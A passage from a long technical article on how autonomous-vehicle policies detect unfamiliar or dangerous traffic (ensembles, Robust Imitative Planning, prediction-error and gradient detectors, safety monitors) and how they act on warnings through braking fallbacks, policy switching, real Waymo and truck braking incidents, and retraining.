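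Tightening the aleatoric limit from 1.5 to 1.0 removed the remaining collisions but added 24 seconds to the average crossing. Adding an epistemic limit instead also removed them, but added less than 2 seconds. These collisions probably happened in situations that were rare in training, where the ensemble members still disagreed. They occurred in about 3 in 1,000 episodes, averaged over five training runs, so the comparison rests on few events. When the crossing traffic was faster than in training, a strict enough epistemic limit kept collisions from increasing, as it had with the simpler ensemble.

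### Cost, larger networks and a real car

The highway ensemble took 72 hours to train on a desktop computer, twice as long as the DQN agent. In the 2021 study, training took 12 hours for the DQN agent, 72 for the ensemble and 96 for the Ensemble Quantile Network. The researchers ran the updates in parallel and say that a better implementation could narrow the gap considerably. The ensemble also needs more computation after training, because every decision requires the output of ten trained networks and ten priors. The extra computation is minor for the truck's small networks but could be a serious problem for the large camera-based networks in production vehicles.

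An ensemble needs less computation if its members share most of their layers. Osband and colleagues tested this on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent sees only the screen and may go hundreds of steps between rewards. The ensemble still explored much better with priors than without. This is encouraging for larger networks, but the result again concerns exploration, and sharing layers may make disagreement less useful as a warning. If the shared layers give the same output for a stopped car as for a slow one, the trained parts of the members receive the same input in both cases, so they cannot disagree more about the stopped car than about the slow one.

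Ensembles have also worked on a physical vehicle. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road, using an ensemble whose members each estimate the distribution of possible returns. The policy maximises the average of the worst outcomes in the ensemble's pooled prediction, rather than relying on a set threshold. Suppose one member predicts a return of 80 with certainty and another predicts 40 with certainty. Taken separately, the worse halves of their predictions average 80 and 40, or 60 overall. If the two predictions are pooled, the worse half averages only 40. Disagreement alone therefore lowers an action's value, so the policy tends to avoid actions on which the members disagree.

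Stachowicz and Levine report that their car had fewer than half as many failures during training and ended up more than 10% faster. Their method also allowed only cautious actions at first and relaxed the limits as the ensemble's predictions for faster driving became more favourable, so disagreement alone does not explain the improvement. Their car was still learning, and each failure added to its data, whereas the highway truck had finished training when it met the stopped car, so its ensemble had to give a useful warning at the first encounter.

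## Other warning signals and when they stay quiet

The ensemble of ten networks gives a warning when its members disagree about the value of an action. Researchers have also built alarms based on disagreement about whole planned paths, errors in predicting the next observation, and the size of the correction a situation would cause in training. All of these measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Another approach predicts whether the vehicle will stay safe over the next few seconds.

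The two aims can conflict. A stopped car in the next lane may be unfamiliar but harmless, while a stopped car hidden behind a truck is dangerous even though the traffic in view looks ordinary.

### Disagreement about planned paths

A policy trained by imitation has no Q-values, but it can score a planned path by how likely an expert driver would be to take it. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used such scores in a method called Robust Imitative Planning (RIP). They trained several networks on the same recorded driving. In a scene $x$, network $k$ gives each possible path $y$ a probability density $q_k(y \mid x)$, and the logarithm of this density is the path's score. The warning signal is the variance of the scores across the networks:

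$$u(y) = \text{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y \mid x)\right]$$

RIP also uses the networks' disagreement to choose a path. Its pessimistic version judges each path by its lowest score and takes the path for which that score is highest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y\ \min_k\ \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

A further term favours paths that end near the destination. Here is an example with made-up scores from three networks approaching a stopped car:

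| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| Brake early | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

Using network 1 alone or averaging all three networks would keep the car at its current speed. The pessimistic rule makes it brake, because one network scores keeping speed as very unlike expert driving.

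This protection works only if at least one network gives the dangerous plan a low score. The scores also measure how closely a plan resembles the expert's driving, not how safe it is. If the recordings contain hardly any hard braking from highway speed, all the networks may score hard braking poorly, and the pessimistic rule could reject the plan that would prevent a crash.

To test the method, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The networks learned from CARLA's built-in autopilot in one town, then drove each of 27 routes ten times. These routes featured unusual turns, hills, roundabouts or a busy town. The table shows the share of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

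| How the method scores a plan | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic network | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of the networks | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| Most pessimistic network | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

The optimistic and pessimistic versions differ only in how they combine the networks' scores, so the gap between their results is good evidence that how a planner uses disagreement matters. The gap is clearest on roundabouts. It is less certain for unusual turns, where the standard errors are 9 to 14 percentage points. Even the best version failed on more than half of the roundabout runs. The single-network method, by contrast, had completed almost every route in a standard CARLA test that lacked such road shapes.

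For each method, Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and recorded the signal four seconds before the crash. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's own score was not. Four seconds may be too short a warning on a highway. In the standstill scene, the truck is 100 m from the stopped car four seconds before impact, and that is the last point at which it can brake in time.

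Sometimes RIP detected an unfamiliar scene but had no good plan for it. An adaptive version, AdaRIP, asks an expert for a path when the variance exceeds a threshold, then follows that path and retrains on it. In the tests, the CARLA autopilot served as the expert, and success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. According to the paper, AdaRIP may need many demonstrations and can forget what it learned earlier. A human expert also could not react in time when the truck is 100 m from the stopped car.

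### Errors in predicting the next observation

A detector can also use a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. One step later, the detector compares the prediction with what happened and treats a large error as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual tests flatter such detectors. Those tests add random noise that is independent from one step to the next, or make a lasting change such as stronger gravity. A smudge on a camera lens instead causes similar errors many steps in a row. To imitate this, the researchers generated noise $Y_t$ that depends on its own earlier values, for example

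$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is new random noise and $\phi$ sets how strongly one value carries over to the next. They kept the strength of the noise constant and changed only its pattern over time, so a detector could not simply react to more noise.

PEDM, the leading prediction-error detector, did little better than guessing. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, averaged 0.59 when the noise distorted the observations and 0.57 when it disturbed the motion itself. The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, which detects unusual patterns in the last ten steps, did better in 30 of 32 tests. The tasks were balancing a pole and controlling simulated arms, not driving.

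The researchers also object to judging each step separately, because several slightly unusual steps in a row can be better evidence than one. They therefore add up the excess over the normal anomaly score $\bar{A}$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A})$$

An alarm sounds when the sum $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. Using a sum could matter for the stopped car. In the 2020 simulator, a car with a free road ahead always sped up, so a prediction model trained there might predict that the stopped car will pull away. If it predicted a speed of 2 m/s after one second, the error would be only 0.1 on the truck network's scale, but it would recur every second.

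Adding up small errors takes time, however. Suppose the normal score is 1.0, the stopped car raises it to 1.3, and the threshold for the sum is 1.4. The car comes into range at 4 seconds, so the model can check its first prediction at 5 seconds. From then on, the sum grows each second by 0.3, the amount above normal. It passes the threshold at 9 seconds, one second after the last chance to brake.

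The experiments show a similar trade-off. After severe changes to the pole-balancing task, PEDM with this summing rule raised an alarm within 3 steps on average, while DEXTER took at least 50. DEXTER was faster after minor changes. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two.

### The correction a situation would cause

During training, the gradient of a network's error gives the direction and size of the correction. A familiar case should need only a small correction. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) uses this idea to detect unfamiliar traffic without changing the network that predicts other vehicles' paths.

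The difficulty is that nobody knows the correct future path at the time of the prediction. The researchers therefore divide the path observed so far into two halves and train an additional network to predict the second half from the first. On the road, both halves are already known. The warning signal is

$$S = \left\|\nabla_h L\right\|, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{second half} \mid \text{first half})$$

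where $L$ is the prediction loss and $h$ is the input to the additional network's last layer. The program calculates the correction but doesn't apply it.

The gradient can distinguish cases that have the same loss. Suppose the network predicts a position with standard deviation $\sigma$ and misses by $e$. Up to a constant, the loss is $e^2/(2\sigma^2) + \ln\sigma$, and the gradient with respect to the predicted position has size $e/\sigma^2$. A 1 m error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m gives a loss of 1.3 and a gradient of 4. A 2 m error with a standard deviation of 3 m also gives a loss of 1.3, but a gradient of only 0.2. The gradient is larger in the first case because the network made a precise prediction that was wrong.

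De Vita and colleagues tested the signal on Shifts, a set of real driving recordings whose test cases include new cities and weather. The gradient reached an AUROC of 0.71, while the loss alone reached 0.51. The best earlier method reached 0.57, and versions of RIP with one or five networks reached 0.51 to 0.53. RIP's poor result is compatible with its success in CARLA, where the test was whether it could predict a crash. A new city does not necessarily require different manoeuvres, so the networks' predictions may rightly be similar there.

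Another test is closer to the case of a speeding driver. The researchers took a second set of recordings, Argoverse, and removed every path whose top speed was above the median. They then checked whether the detector flagged these faster paths as new. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the best alternative. However, the removed paths were the faster half of recorded traffic, and a driver at 55 m/s is much rarer and more extreme.

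In the Argoverse tests, unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, although the method assumes the opposite. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so many paths. An alarm set to respond to large gradients would miss many of these unfamiliar cases, and its developer would need examples of unfamiliar traffic to discover the problem.

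### Predicting danger instead of unfamiliarity

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong way to judge whether a controller is safe. They trained a small DQN to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the pole stayed up even though the movements were very unlike those in training, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have interrupted a controller that was working well.

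Their alternative is to predict the coming movements and check them against a safety rule. For a rule that the vehicle must stay at least a distance $c$ from every obstacle, the predicted safety margin is

$$\hat{\rho} = \min_{t}\ \min_{i}\ \left(\hat{d}_i(t) - c\right)$$

where $\hat{d}_i(t)$ is the predicted distance to obstacle $i$ at time $t$. The monitor looks five steps ahead and raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction errors. That allowance grows when recent predictions have been too optimistic and shrinks when they have been cautious enough, a method called adaptive conformal prediction.

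With five one-second steps, a minimum distance of 5.4 m and no allowance, the monitor would raise an alarm for the highway truck at 7 seconds. The truck would then be 125 m from the stopped car, five seconds from reaching it, and one second from its last chance to brake. But the monitor also relies on a learned prediction. If that prediction had the stopped car pulling away at 2 m/s², the alarm would come at 8 seconds, which would be in time only if the truck braked at once.

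Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track and then met up to five. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicts, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. These are the results for five vehicles:

| Version of the monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| With the adaptive allowance | 0.97 | 0.54 |
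| With the allowance and retraining | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The full version missed few violations, but 41 of 100 alarms were false. It had also learned from its prediction errors in the changed traffic, so its result does not show how well it would handle a first encounter.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any change in traffic, but only as a long-run average. With the researchers' settings, the share of predictions that are too optimistic by more than the allowance is at most

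$$0.1 + \frac{21}{T}$$

over $T$ steps. Over 210 steps, that is 20%. The truck makes only five decisions between detecting the stopped car and its last chance to brake, and over five steps the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Even in the long run, the permitted errors could cluster in the most dangerous moments.

The gradient signal also worked best at predicting danger. In a highway simulator, De Vita and colleagues trained policies to merge, cross an intersection and drive through a roundabout. They trained the detector on 10,000 safe episodes and tested it on 1,000 safe ones and 1,000 that ended in a collision. One second before impact, its AUROC was 0.999 for merging and 0.96 for each of the other two tasks. A simpler detector, based on reconstructing the observed path, matched it for merging but reached only 0.64 at the intersection.

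These results are much better than the 0.71 for new cities and weather, but they concern policies driving in the kinds of traffic they had trained for. The signal also came late for highway driving. If the truck braked hard one second before reaching the stopped car, it would still hit the car at 21 m/s.

### Uncertainty in familiar traffic

High uncertainty can also arise in traffic like that in the policy's training data, because other drivers are hard to predict. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner, EnDfuser, that generates 128 possible paths for each camera and laser reading. EnDfuser is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path in several steps, so different noise gives different paths. One trained network generates all 128 paths, whereas the members of the earlier ensembles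 were trained separately. The warning signal is the variance of the speeds that the paths imply.

The researchers examined the 100 moments with the highest variance during one set of test drives in towns from the training data. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, for example while changing lanes or crossing a junction. They found no visible cause for the other 17. Collisions occurred in 7 of the 100 scenes and other unsafe behaviour in 9 more. High variance therefore often coincided with demanding traffic, but most of these moments involved no collision or unsafe behaviour.

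Much of this uncertainty is probably aleatoric. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that the variance can't be used to distinguish it from uncertainty due to a lack of experience. If the alarm threshold is high enough to prevent alarms at ordinary junctions, a speeding driver might therefore not trigger the alarm either.

Examining only the 100 strongest alarms also can't show how many dangers raised no alarm. The researchers report that the planner missed some safety-critical situations, possibly because the training data contained too few examples of them and those examples were one-sided. If the driver keeps going in nearly every training example of an approach to another vehicle, all 128 paths may keep going too. Each path covers only two seconds, or 50 m at 25 m/s, so a stopped car 100 m ahead might not affect the paths.

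A simple rule that stopped the car when the variance was too high reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre in one benchmark and from 1.10 to 1.02 in another. The overall driving score rose by 1.7 points in the first but fell by 0.7 in the second, where the car ran out of time more often. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs, so the rule's benefit is uncertain.

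### A stopped car hidden behind a truck

In the 2020 simulator, the policy received data on every vehicle within 200 m, even those hidden behind others. Real sensors can miss a car hidden by a large vehicle. For example, the ego truck might follow another truck at 25 m/s with a 2.5-second gap, or 62.5 m. If the truck ahead is 16 m long and leaves the lane 10 m before a stopped car, the ego truck first detects the car 88.5 m ahead. It can stop if it brakes hard immediately, but if it waits one second, it hits the car at 11 m/s.

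Before the truck ahead moves, probably none of the signals will give a warning. Following a truck at a steady distance is familiar, so the networks should produce similar paths and Q-values. The truck continues as the prediction model forecasts, and the gradient is small for the same reason. The safety monitor checks the distance only to known obstacles, and Lin and colleagues assume that all their positions are known without error.

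A detector that needs a history of the car's movement can't react as soon as the car appears. An ensemble that evaluates each moment separately could, which is an advantage here, but it would still have no extra time.

Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, describes a related failure called "observability blindness". In a highway simulator, a policy received the positions and speeds of the four nearest vehicles, but the program randomly hid some vehicles by replacing their values with zeros. Five networks learned to predict the next observation. Where a vehicle was hidden, the training target was also zero, so the networks could all be correct by predicting zero, and their predictions had no reason to differ over the missing information.

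This disagreement was supposed to control how much the policy copied a teacher that could see every vehicle, with more copying when disagreement was high. But even when the program hid each vehicle half the time, copying stayed clearly above its minimum for only about 2,800 of 50,000 steps. A schedule that steadily reduced copying and ignored the disagreement gave a better average return over three training runs, 116.5 compared with 89.2.

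Haklidir blames the prediction target, and the zeros make that plausible. The decline in copying is weaker evidence, because it happened even sooner when few vehicles were hidden. The networks' disagreement was low but not zero. Each vehicle was also hidden independently at each step, so it could reappear a moment later. A car behind a truck can stay hidden for several seconds, and Haklidir notes that such lasting concealment might increase disagreement.

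The proposed remedy, which Haklidir did not test, is to train the networks to predict all vehicles, including those missing from the input. The target would then contain the stopped car, so predicting zero would no longer match it. But the networks may still not disagree, because well-trained networks could all learn how often a truck hides a stopped car, as they could at a blind junction. A rule to keep a longer distance when the view is blocked would not depend on disagreement between networks.

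### Tests with speeding and stopped vehicles

Hoel and colleagues tested their ensemble on both a speeding car and a stopped car. The studies of the other signals do not give separate highway results for either scene, so the table shows their closest tests.

| Signal | Closest test | Main difference from the highway scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about paths | Unfamiliar turns, hills, roundabouts and a busy town | Mostly changes the road, not one vehicle's speed |
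| Prediction error | Noise and altered physics in control tasks | No traffic |
| Gradient size | Recorded paths faster than the median, and collisions in a simulator | Ordinary fast driving, or known types of traffic |
| Predicted safety | Stationary walls, and up to five vehicles on a race track | No stopped car in a highway lane |
| Spread of generated paths | Simulated routes with staged hazards | No separate results for stopped or speeding cars |

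A stationary wall poses some of the same difficulty as a stopped car, since neither will move out of the way. But Lin and colleagues' small car had encountered walls throughout its training. The change was in its laser sensor, which lost some of its rays or became noisy. When five of the 21 rays were missing, the monitor with the adaptive allowance predicted only 56% of violations. Retraining on such cases raised this to 94%.

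## Acting on a warning: fallback actions and further training

A warning helps only if the vehicle can then do something safer than follow its policy. Engineers have to choose this fallback action in advance, without knowing which situation will trigger it. They can also use warnings later to find situations that the training traffic should have included.

### Braking hard in lane

In the 2020 highway study, the fallback was to stay in lane and brake at 4 m/s². This prevented the collision with the stopped car. But if no action ever becomes certain enough, the truck itself stops in a highway lane after 6.25 seconds and 78 m.

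Whether hard braking is safe depends on the traffic behind. Suppose a car follows 20 m behind the truck, both at 25 m/s, and the truck brakes at 4 m/s². If the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the truck has slowed to 19 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 15.5 m before the car starts braking. The driver must then brake at about 5.2 m/s² to avoid a collision. Most cars can do this on a dry road, but the study's reward penalised the truck for making another vehicle brake harder than 4.5 m/s². If the driver brakes only as hard as the truck, the car hits it at a closing speed of 6 m/s. If the driver looks away for 3 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2 m and the car is closing at 12 m/s.

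Gentle braking leaves much more room for such mistakes. At 1 m/s², the distracted driver loses only 4.5 m of the gap in those 3 seconds. In the standstill scene, the truck can brake gently for 7 seconds before it has to brake hard, so the drivers behind would see its brake lights well in advance. But this two-stage fallback needs an early warning. If a truck ahead pulls out and reveals a stopped car 88.5 m away, only immediate hard braking is enough.

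### Stopping only before the junction

In their intersection tests, Hoel and colleagues used a fallback that depends on the truck's position. If the truck can stop before the junction by braking at no more than 3 m/s², it does. Otherwise it takes the action its policy recommends.

Braking at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s, the truck needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 m to stop. If it starts braking 30 m before the junction, it stops 7.5 m inside it. The researchers note that always stopping could therefore leave the truck in the junction and cause more collisions. This danger is greater in their simulator than on a real road because the simulated crossing cars ignore the truck. Real drivers would usually try to stop, but a truck across their lane is still a hazard.

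The drawback is that a warning has no effect if it comes too late for the truck to stop. The policy then keeps control, however uncertain it is.

A highway has no stop line, and the 2020 fallback did not search for the nearest equivalents, a shoulder or an exit. Hoel and colleagues expect a real vehicle to use a more advanced backup, such as one based on optimal control, which calculates the best path under given limits.

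### Switching to a cautious policy

A vehicle can also hand control to a second learned policy that drives more carefully. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two DQNs on a simulated four-lane highway with 50 other cars. In training, the cautious DQN received only a penalty for collisions, while the fast one also received a reward for speed.

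Another network forecasts the distance $\ell$ in metres to the nearest vehicle three steps ahead. The program converts this distance into a risk score:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{0.1\ell}}$$

The score is 1 at zero distance, 0.54 at 10 m and 0.24 at 20 m. The cautious policy drives whenever

$$\tilde{\ell} + q \geq q_{\text{safe}}$$

where $q_{\text{safe}}$ is a fixed limit and $q$ is an allowance for forecast errors. The program adjusts the allowance after checking each forecast against what happened:

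$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the error was larger than the allowance and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an error above the allowance raises it nine times as much as an error within the allowance lowers it, so in the long run about 10% of errors exceed the allowance.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1, the limit is 0.5, the allowance is 0.10 and the forecast distance is 20 m. The sum is 0.34, so the fast policy drives. After two excessive errors in a row, the allowance is 0.28 and the sum is 0.52, so the cautious policy takes over although the forecast distance has not changed. If a third excessive error follows, switching back takes eleven acceptable forecasts.

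Huang and colleagues trained everything with the vehicle's own speed kept between 20 and 30 m/s, then raised the upper limit. Each run ended with a collision or after 40 seconds. The table shows averages over 500 runs.

| Permitted speed | Fast policy: duration | Fast policy: speed | Switching: duration | Switching: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m/s, as in training | 33.6 s | 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s | 24.2 m/s |
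| 20–40 m/s | 19.4 s | 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s | 23.9 m/s |
| 20–50 m/s | 13.3 s | 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s | 25.3 m/s |

With switching, the vehicle averaged about 25 m/s even when it was free to drive at 50, so it spent much of its time at familiar speeds. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that after enough errors the policy can reach conditions in which the forecasts improve, for instance by slowing down. In the two highway scenes, the unfamiliar speed is another vehicle's, and the truck can't change it.

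The simulator also rules out both scenes. No policy could drive slower than 20 m/s, so none could stop behind a stationary car. The vehicle received data only on cars ahead, so a speeding car coming from behind would not have affected the forecast.

Slow driving does not fully explain the result. When the researchers varied the limit $q_{\text{safe}}$, switching gave higher speeds than five alternatives at the same average run length. One alternative was an ensemble of five networks, but they forecast distances rather than Q-values, so we can't infer from this comparison how switching would perform against the truck's ensemble.

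In the truck example, the rule can switch policies too late. If each step lasts one second, the forecast reaches 3 seconds ahead. At the truck's last chance to brake, the stopped car is 100 m away, so a perfect forecast would predict a gap of 25 m, giving a risk score of only 0.15. With a limit of 0.5 and no allowance, the switch would come one second too late. A limit of 0.15 would work, but the cautious policy would then take over whenever any vehicle was likely to be within 25 m.

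Huang and colleagues also tried giving the allowance to a single policy as an extra input, so it could learn when to be careful. With speeds of up to 50 m/s, this policy lasted 20.1 seconds on average, and a version without the allowance lasted 20.3 seconds. The researchers suspect that the policy never learned what to do when the allowance was large because it was always small in training.

Later studies have used related limits to trigger other responses. The 2025 safety monitor by Lin and colleagues raises an alarm. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) tests stopping the car when its uncertainty exceeds 90% of the values recorded in a separate set of test drives. At busy simulated intersections, this raised the success rate of the paper's best policy from 73.5% to 76%, a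 gain smaller than the variation between runs. Neither study tests switching between two policies on a highway.

### When the stop is the hazard

In October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo that the company had not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right lane about 30 m past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes the sequence of events from Waymo's crash report. Four vehicles entered the freeway and got around the Waymo in the next 2 minutes and 18 seconds. Then an SUV tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain.

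The Waymo was not part of the collision. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the company's report to the regulator, lists its speed as 0 mph and its automated driving system as engaged. This stop would look harmless to a developer that counted only impacts involving its own vehicles. The vehicle stopped because of a limit on where it could drive, not because of disagreement within an ensemble, so the case is evidence about the fallback but not about any warning signal.

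A shared fallback can also stop many vehicles at once. When a power outage knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, a number of Waymos blocked streets. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other cars had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In nearly all the crashes where the Waymo may have made a mistake, it had stopped in the wrong place or for too long. But the review relies on Waymo's own reports, and most of the crashes appear to have been other drivers' fault. Waymo also estimates that its vehicles have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Bad stops are therefore a drawback of caution, but they don't show that caution makes the fleet less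 safe overall.

Needless braking is also a problem in trucks with human drivers. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a truck's sensors indicate an imminent collision. In May 2023, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022 after receiving 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road. Some trucks lost little speed, while others stopped completely in the travel lane. The inquiry covers about 250,000 trucks, according to AP's *US opens probe into Freightliner trucks automatically braking without obstacle in road*.

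NHTSA moved the inquiry to a more detailed stage on 23 October 2025 (The Brake Report, 2025). The agency's opening document for this stage lists 347 reports, including 24 crashes and 13 incidents with injuries. It also lists one fatal incident but zero deaths, so it does not establish that anyone died. The inquiry was still open on 27 April 2026, when NHTSA sent Daimler *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

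These are allegations under investigation, and they don't show how many crashes the same brakes prevented. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) cites an NHTSA estimate that such systems can prevent 28,000 collisions a year. Even so, the reports contradict the assumption that a vehicle can always brake without risk when its driving system is uncertain.

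### Missed hazards and needless stops

If engineers lower the uncertainty threshold, the truck reacts to weaker warnings. It misses fewer hazards but stops needlessly more often. For a threshold $c$, the expected number of collisions is roughly

$$H(c) = D\,m(c) + N(c)\,h$$

where $D$ is the number of dangerous situations, $m(c)$ the share that the truck misses, $N(c)$ the number of needless stops, and $h$ the chance that a needless stop causes a collision.

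Suppose a fleet meets 10 dangerous situations. With a low warning threshold, it misses one of them and makes 1,000 needless stops. With a higher threshold, it misses four and makes 10 needless stops. The lower threshold prevents three more collisions but causes 990 more needless stops, so it reduces total collisions only if fewer than one in 330 of those extra stops causes a collision.

The risk that a needless stop causes a collision depends on the road. In the intersection tests, a needless stop led at worst to a timeout, so a strict warning threshold seemed to do little harm. On a highway with cars close behind, the same threshold could cause more collisions than it prevents.

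A better trigger can reduce both kinds of error. Cao and colleagues compared safeguards on a simulated three-lane highway with aggressive drivers, testing each in 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds. The simplest safeguard braked at 4 m/s² in lane whenever the vehicle could not stop in time if the car ahead braked fully. Another could also change lanes but assumed worst-case behavior from other drivers. The researchers' own safeguard simulated what would happen if the driving policy stayed in control. It intervened only if it predicted a clearly safer outcome from another action.

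| Safeguard | Possible actions | Collisions | Hard brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | Brake | 61 | 666 |
| Simulated outcomes | Brake | 54 | 420 |
| Worst-case rule | Brake or change lane | 66 | 687 |
| Simulated outcomes | Brake or change lane | 43 | 28 |

The difference between 61 and 54 collisions could easily be chance, but the fall in hard braking is too large to be chance. When the safeguard could also steer, it made about 340 lane changes and almost never braked hard. A fallback that only brakes therefore gives up a useful option, although the blocked centre lane would have made a lane change impossible in the standstill scene.

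The other drivers in these tests all had desired speeds between 27 and 35 m/s, so no test included a permanently stopped car or one driving at 55 m/s. The safeguard's simulated outcomes also depend on models of how drivers behave. If those models assume that every driver wants to move, the safeguard might simulate a stopped car pulling away.

### Adding the missing vehicles to training

Adding speeding and stopped vehicles to the training traffic would be a more direct response to the two crashes. Only the simulator's settings excluded them, and simulated crashes harm nobody. The DQN agent already braked for the stopped car, so more practice could teach it to brake sooner.

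The designers would still have to decide how often such vehicles appear. If they drew each car's desired speed uniformly from 0 to 55 m/s, about 37% of episodes with 25 cars would include at least one car with a desired speed below 1 m/s. Adding a stopped car to 1% of episodes would distort the traffic much less. Five million one-second steps make at least 50,000 episodes, so the agent would still encounter a stopped car in at least 500 of them.

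Designers can't add every highway scene to training by hand. Besides speeding drivers and stopped cars, there are wrong-way drivers, lost cargo and trailers that swing across two lanes. Engineers turned to learning because they could not list every situation in advance, and adding scenes by hand brings that problem back. Designers can instead widen the ranges of speeds, gaps and braking used in training. Speeding drivers and stopped cars are the two ends of one such range. Wider ranges still don't create new kinds of objects, and combinations multiply quickly, since six conditions with ten settings each make a million cases.

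Critics also argue that common cases swamp rare ones. If a stopped car appears in one decision in 10,000, five million training steps contain only about 500 such decisions. A batch of 32 experiences would include one about every 300 updates. Designers can answer this by making rare cases more frequent in the simulator, then correcting for it when they estimate the policy's collision rate on real roads. Cao and colleagues made this correction in their tests. They sampled $N$ situations $x_i$ from traffic that was more aggressive than normal and estimated the normal collision rate as

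$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the probability of the situation in normal driving and $q$ its probability in the simulator. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 drives on the road but once in 100 in the simulator, a collision there counts as 0.001.

The correction can reverse the ranking of two policies. With the researchers' safeguard and lane changes allowed, a human-like policy collided 10.6 times per 1,000 km in aggressive traffic, compared with 6.0 for a simpler car-following policy. In normal traffic, the estimates were 1.4 collisions per million kilometres for the human-like policy and 2.4 for the car-following policy. Cao and colleagues explain that the human-like policy moves to emptier lanes. A developer who compared the two only in aggressive traffic would choose the policy with the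 higher estimated collision rate in normal traffic.

The remaining objection is that added caution slows the car's progress. A policy that has crashed into many stopped cars in training may slow down whenever a vehicle ahead does something slightly odd. Choosing training cases carefully should limit this problem, and several methods are meant to automate the choice.

### Selecting cases by uncertainty

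Hoel and colleagues suggest using the ensemble's disagreement to choose situations for further training. A truck trained in a simulator would drive on real roads, and the program would automatically add situations with high epistemic uncertainty to the simulator. This is a good way to handle the endless list of possible situations, because nobody would have to think of them beforehand.

The researchers did not test the idea. The adaptive version of Robust Imitative Planning offers some support, since it improved with more expert demonstrations. But the selection depends on how well disagreement identifies the moments that need training. A stopped car hidden behind a truck probably causes no disagreement, so the program would not select the moments before it appears, when the truck should have kept a longer distance. A harmless stopped car in the next lane could take up training time instead.

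### Learning from drivers' interventions

Test drivers who supervise automated cars take over when something looks wrong. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these takeovers as training cases, after filtering out those that the policy did not cause. Drivers also sometimes take over for no particular reason, and retraining on such cases could make a policy worse.

The method sorts takeovers by whether another road user did something unfamiliar. A network trained on the policy's past experience generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second later. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under this forecast, the program marks the behaviour as unfamiliar. It works backwards from the takeover to find when the unfamiliar behaviour began, and discards the case if it finds none.

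For the remaining cases, the program builds a simulated scene around the recording, which can produce many different training episodes. The road user whose behaviour led to the takeover repeats that behaviour in some episodes and reacts in varied ways in others.

Zhou and colleagues examined 2,843 takeovers in Chinese cities and rebuilt 200 cases in the CARLA simulator, 100 in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cuts in sharply. They retrained the policy on fewer than 5% of the cases. In the table, a stuck run is one that neither collided nor passed.

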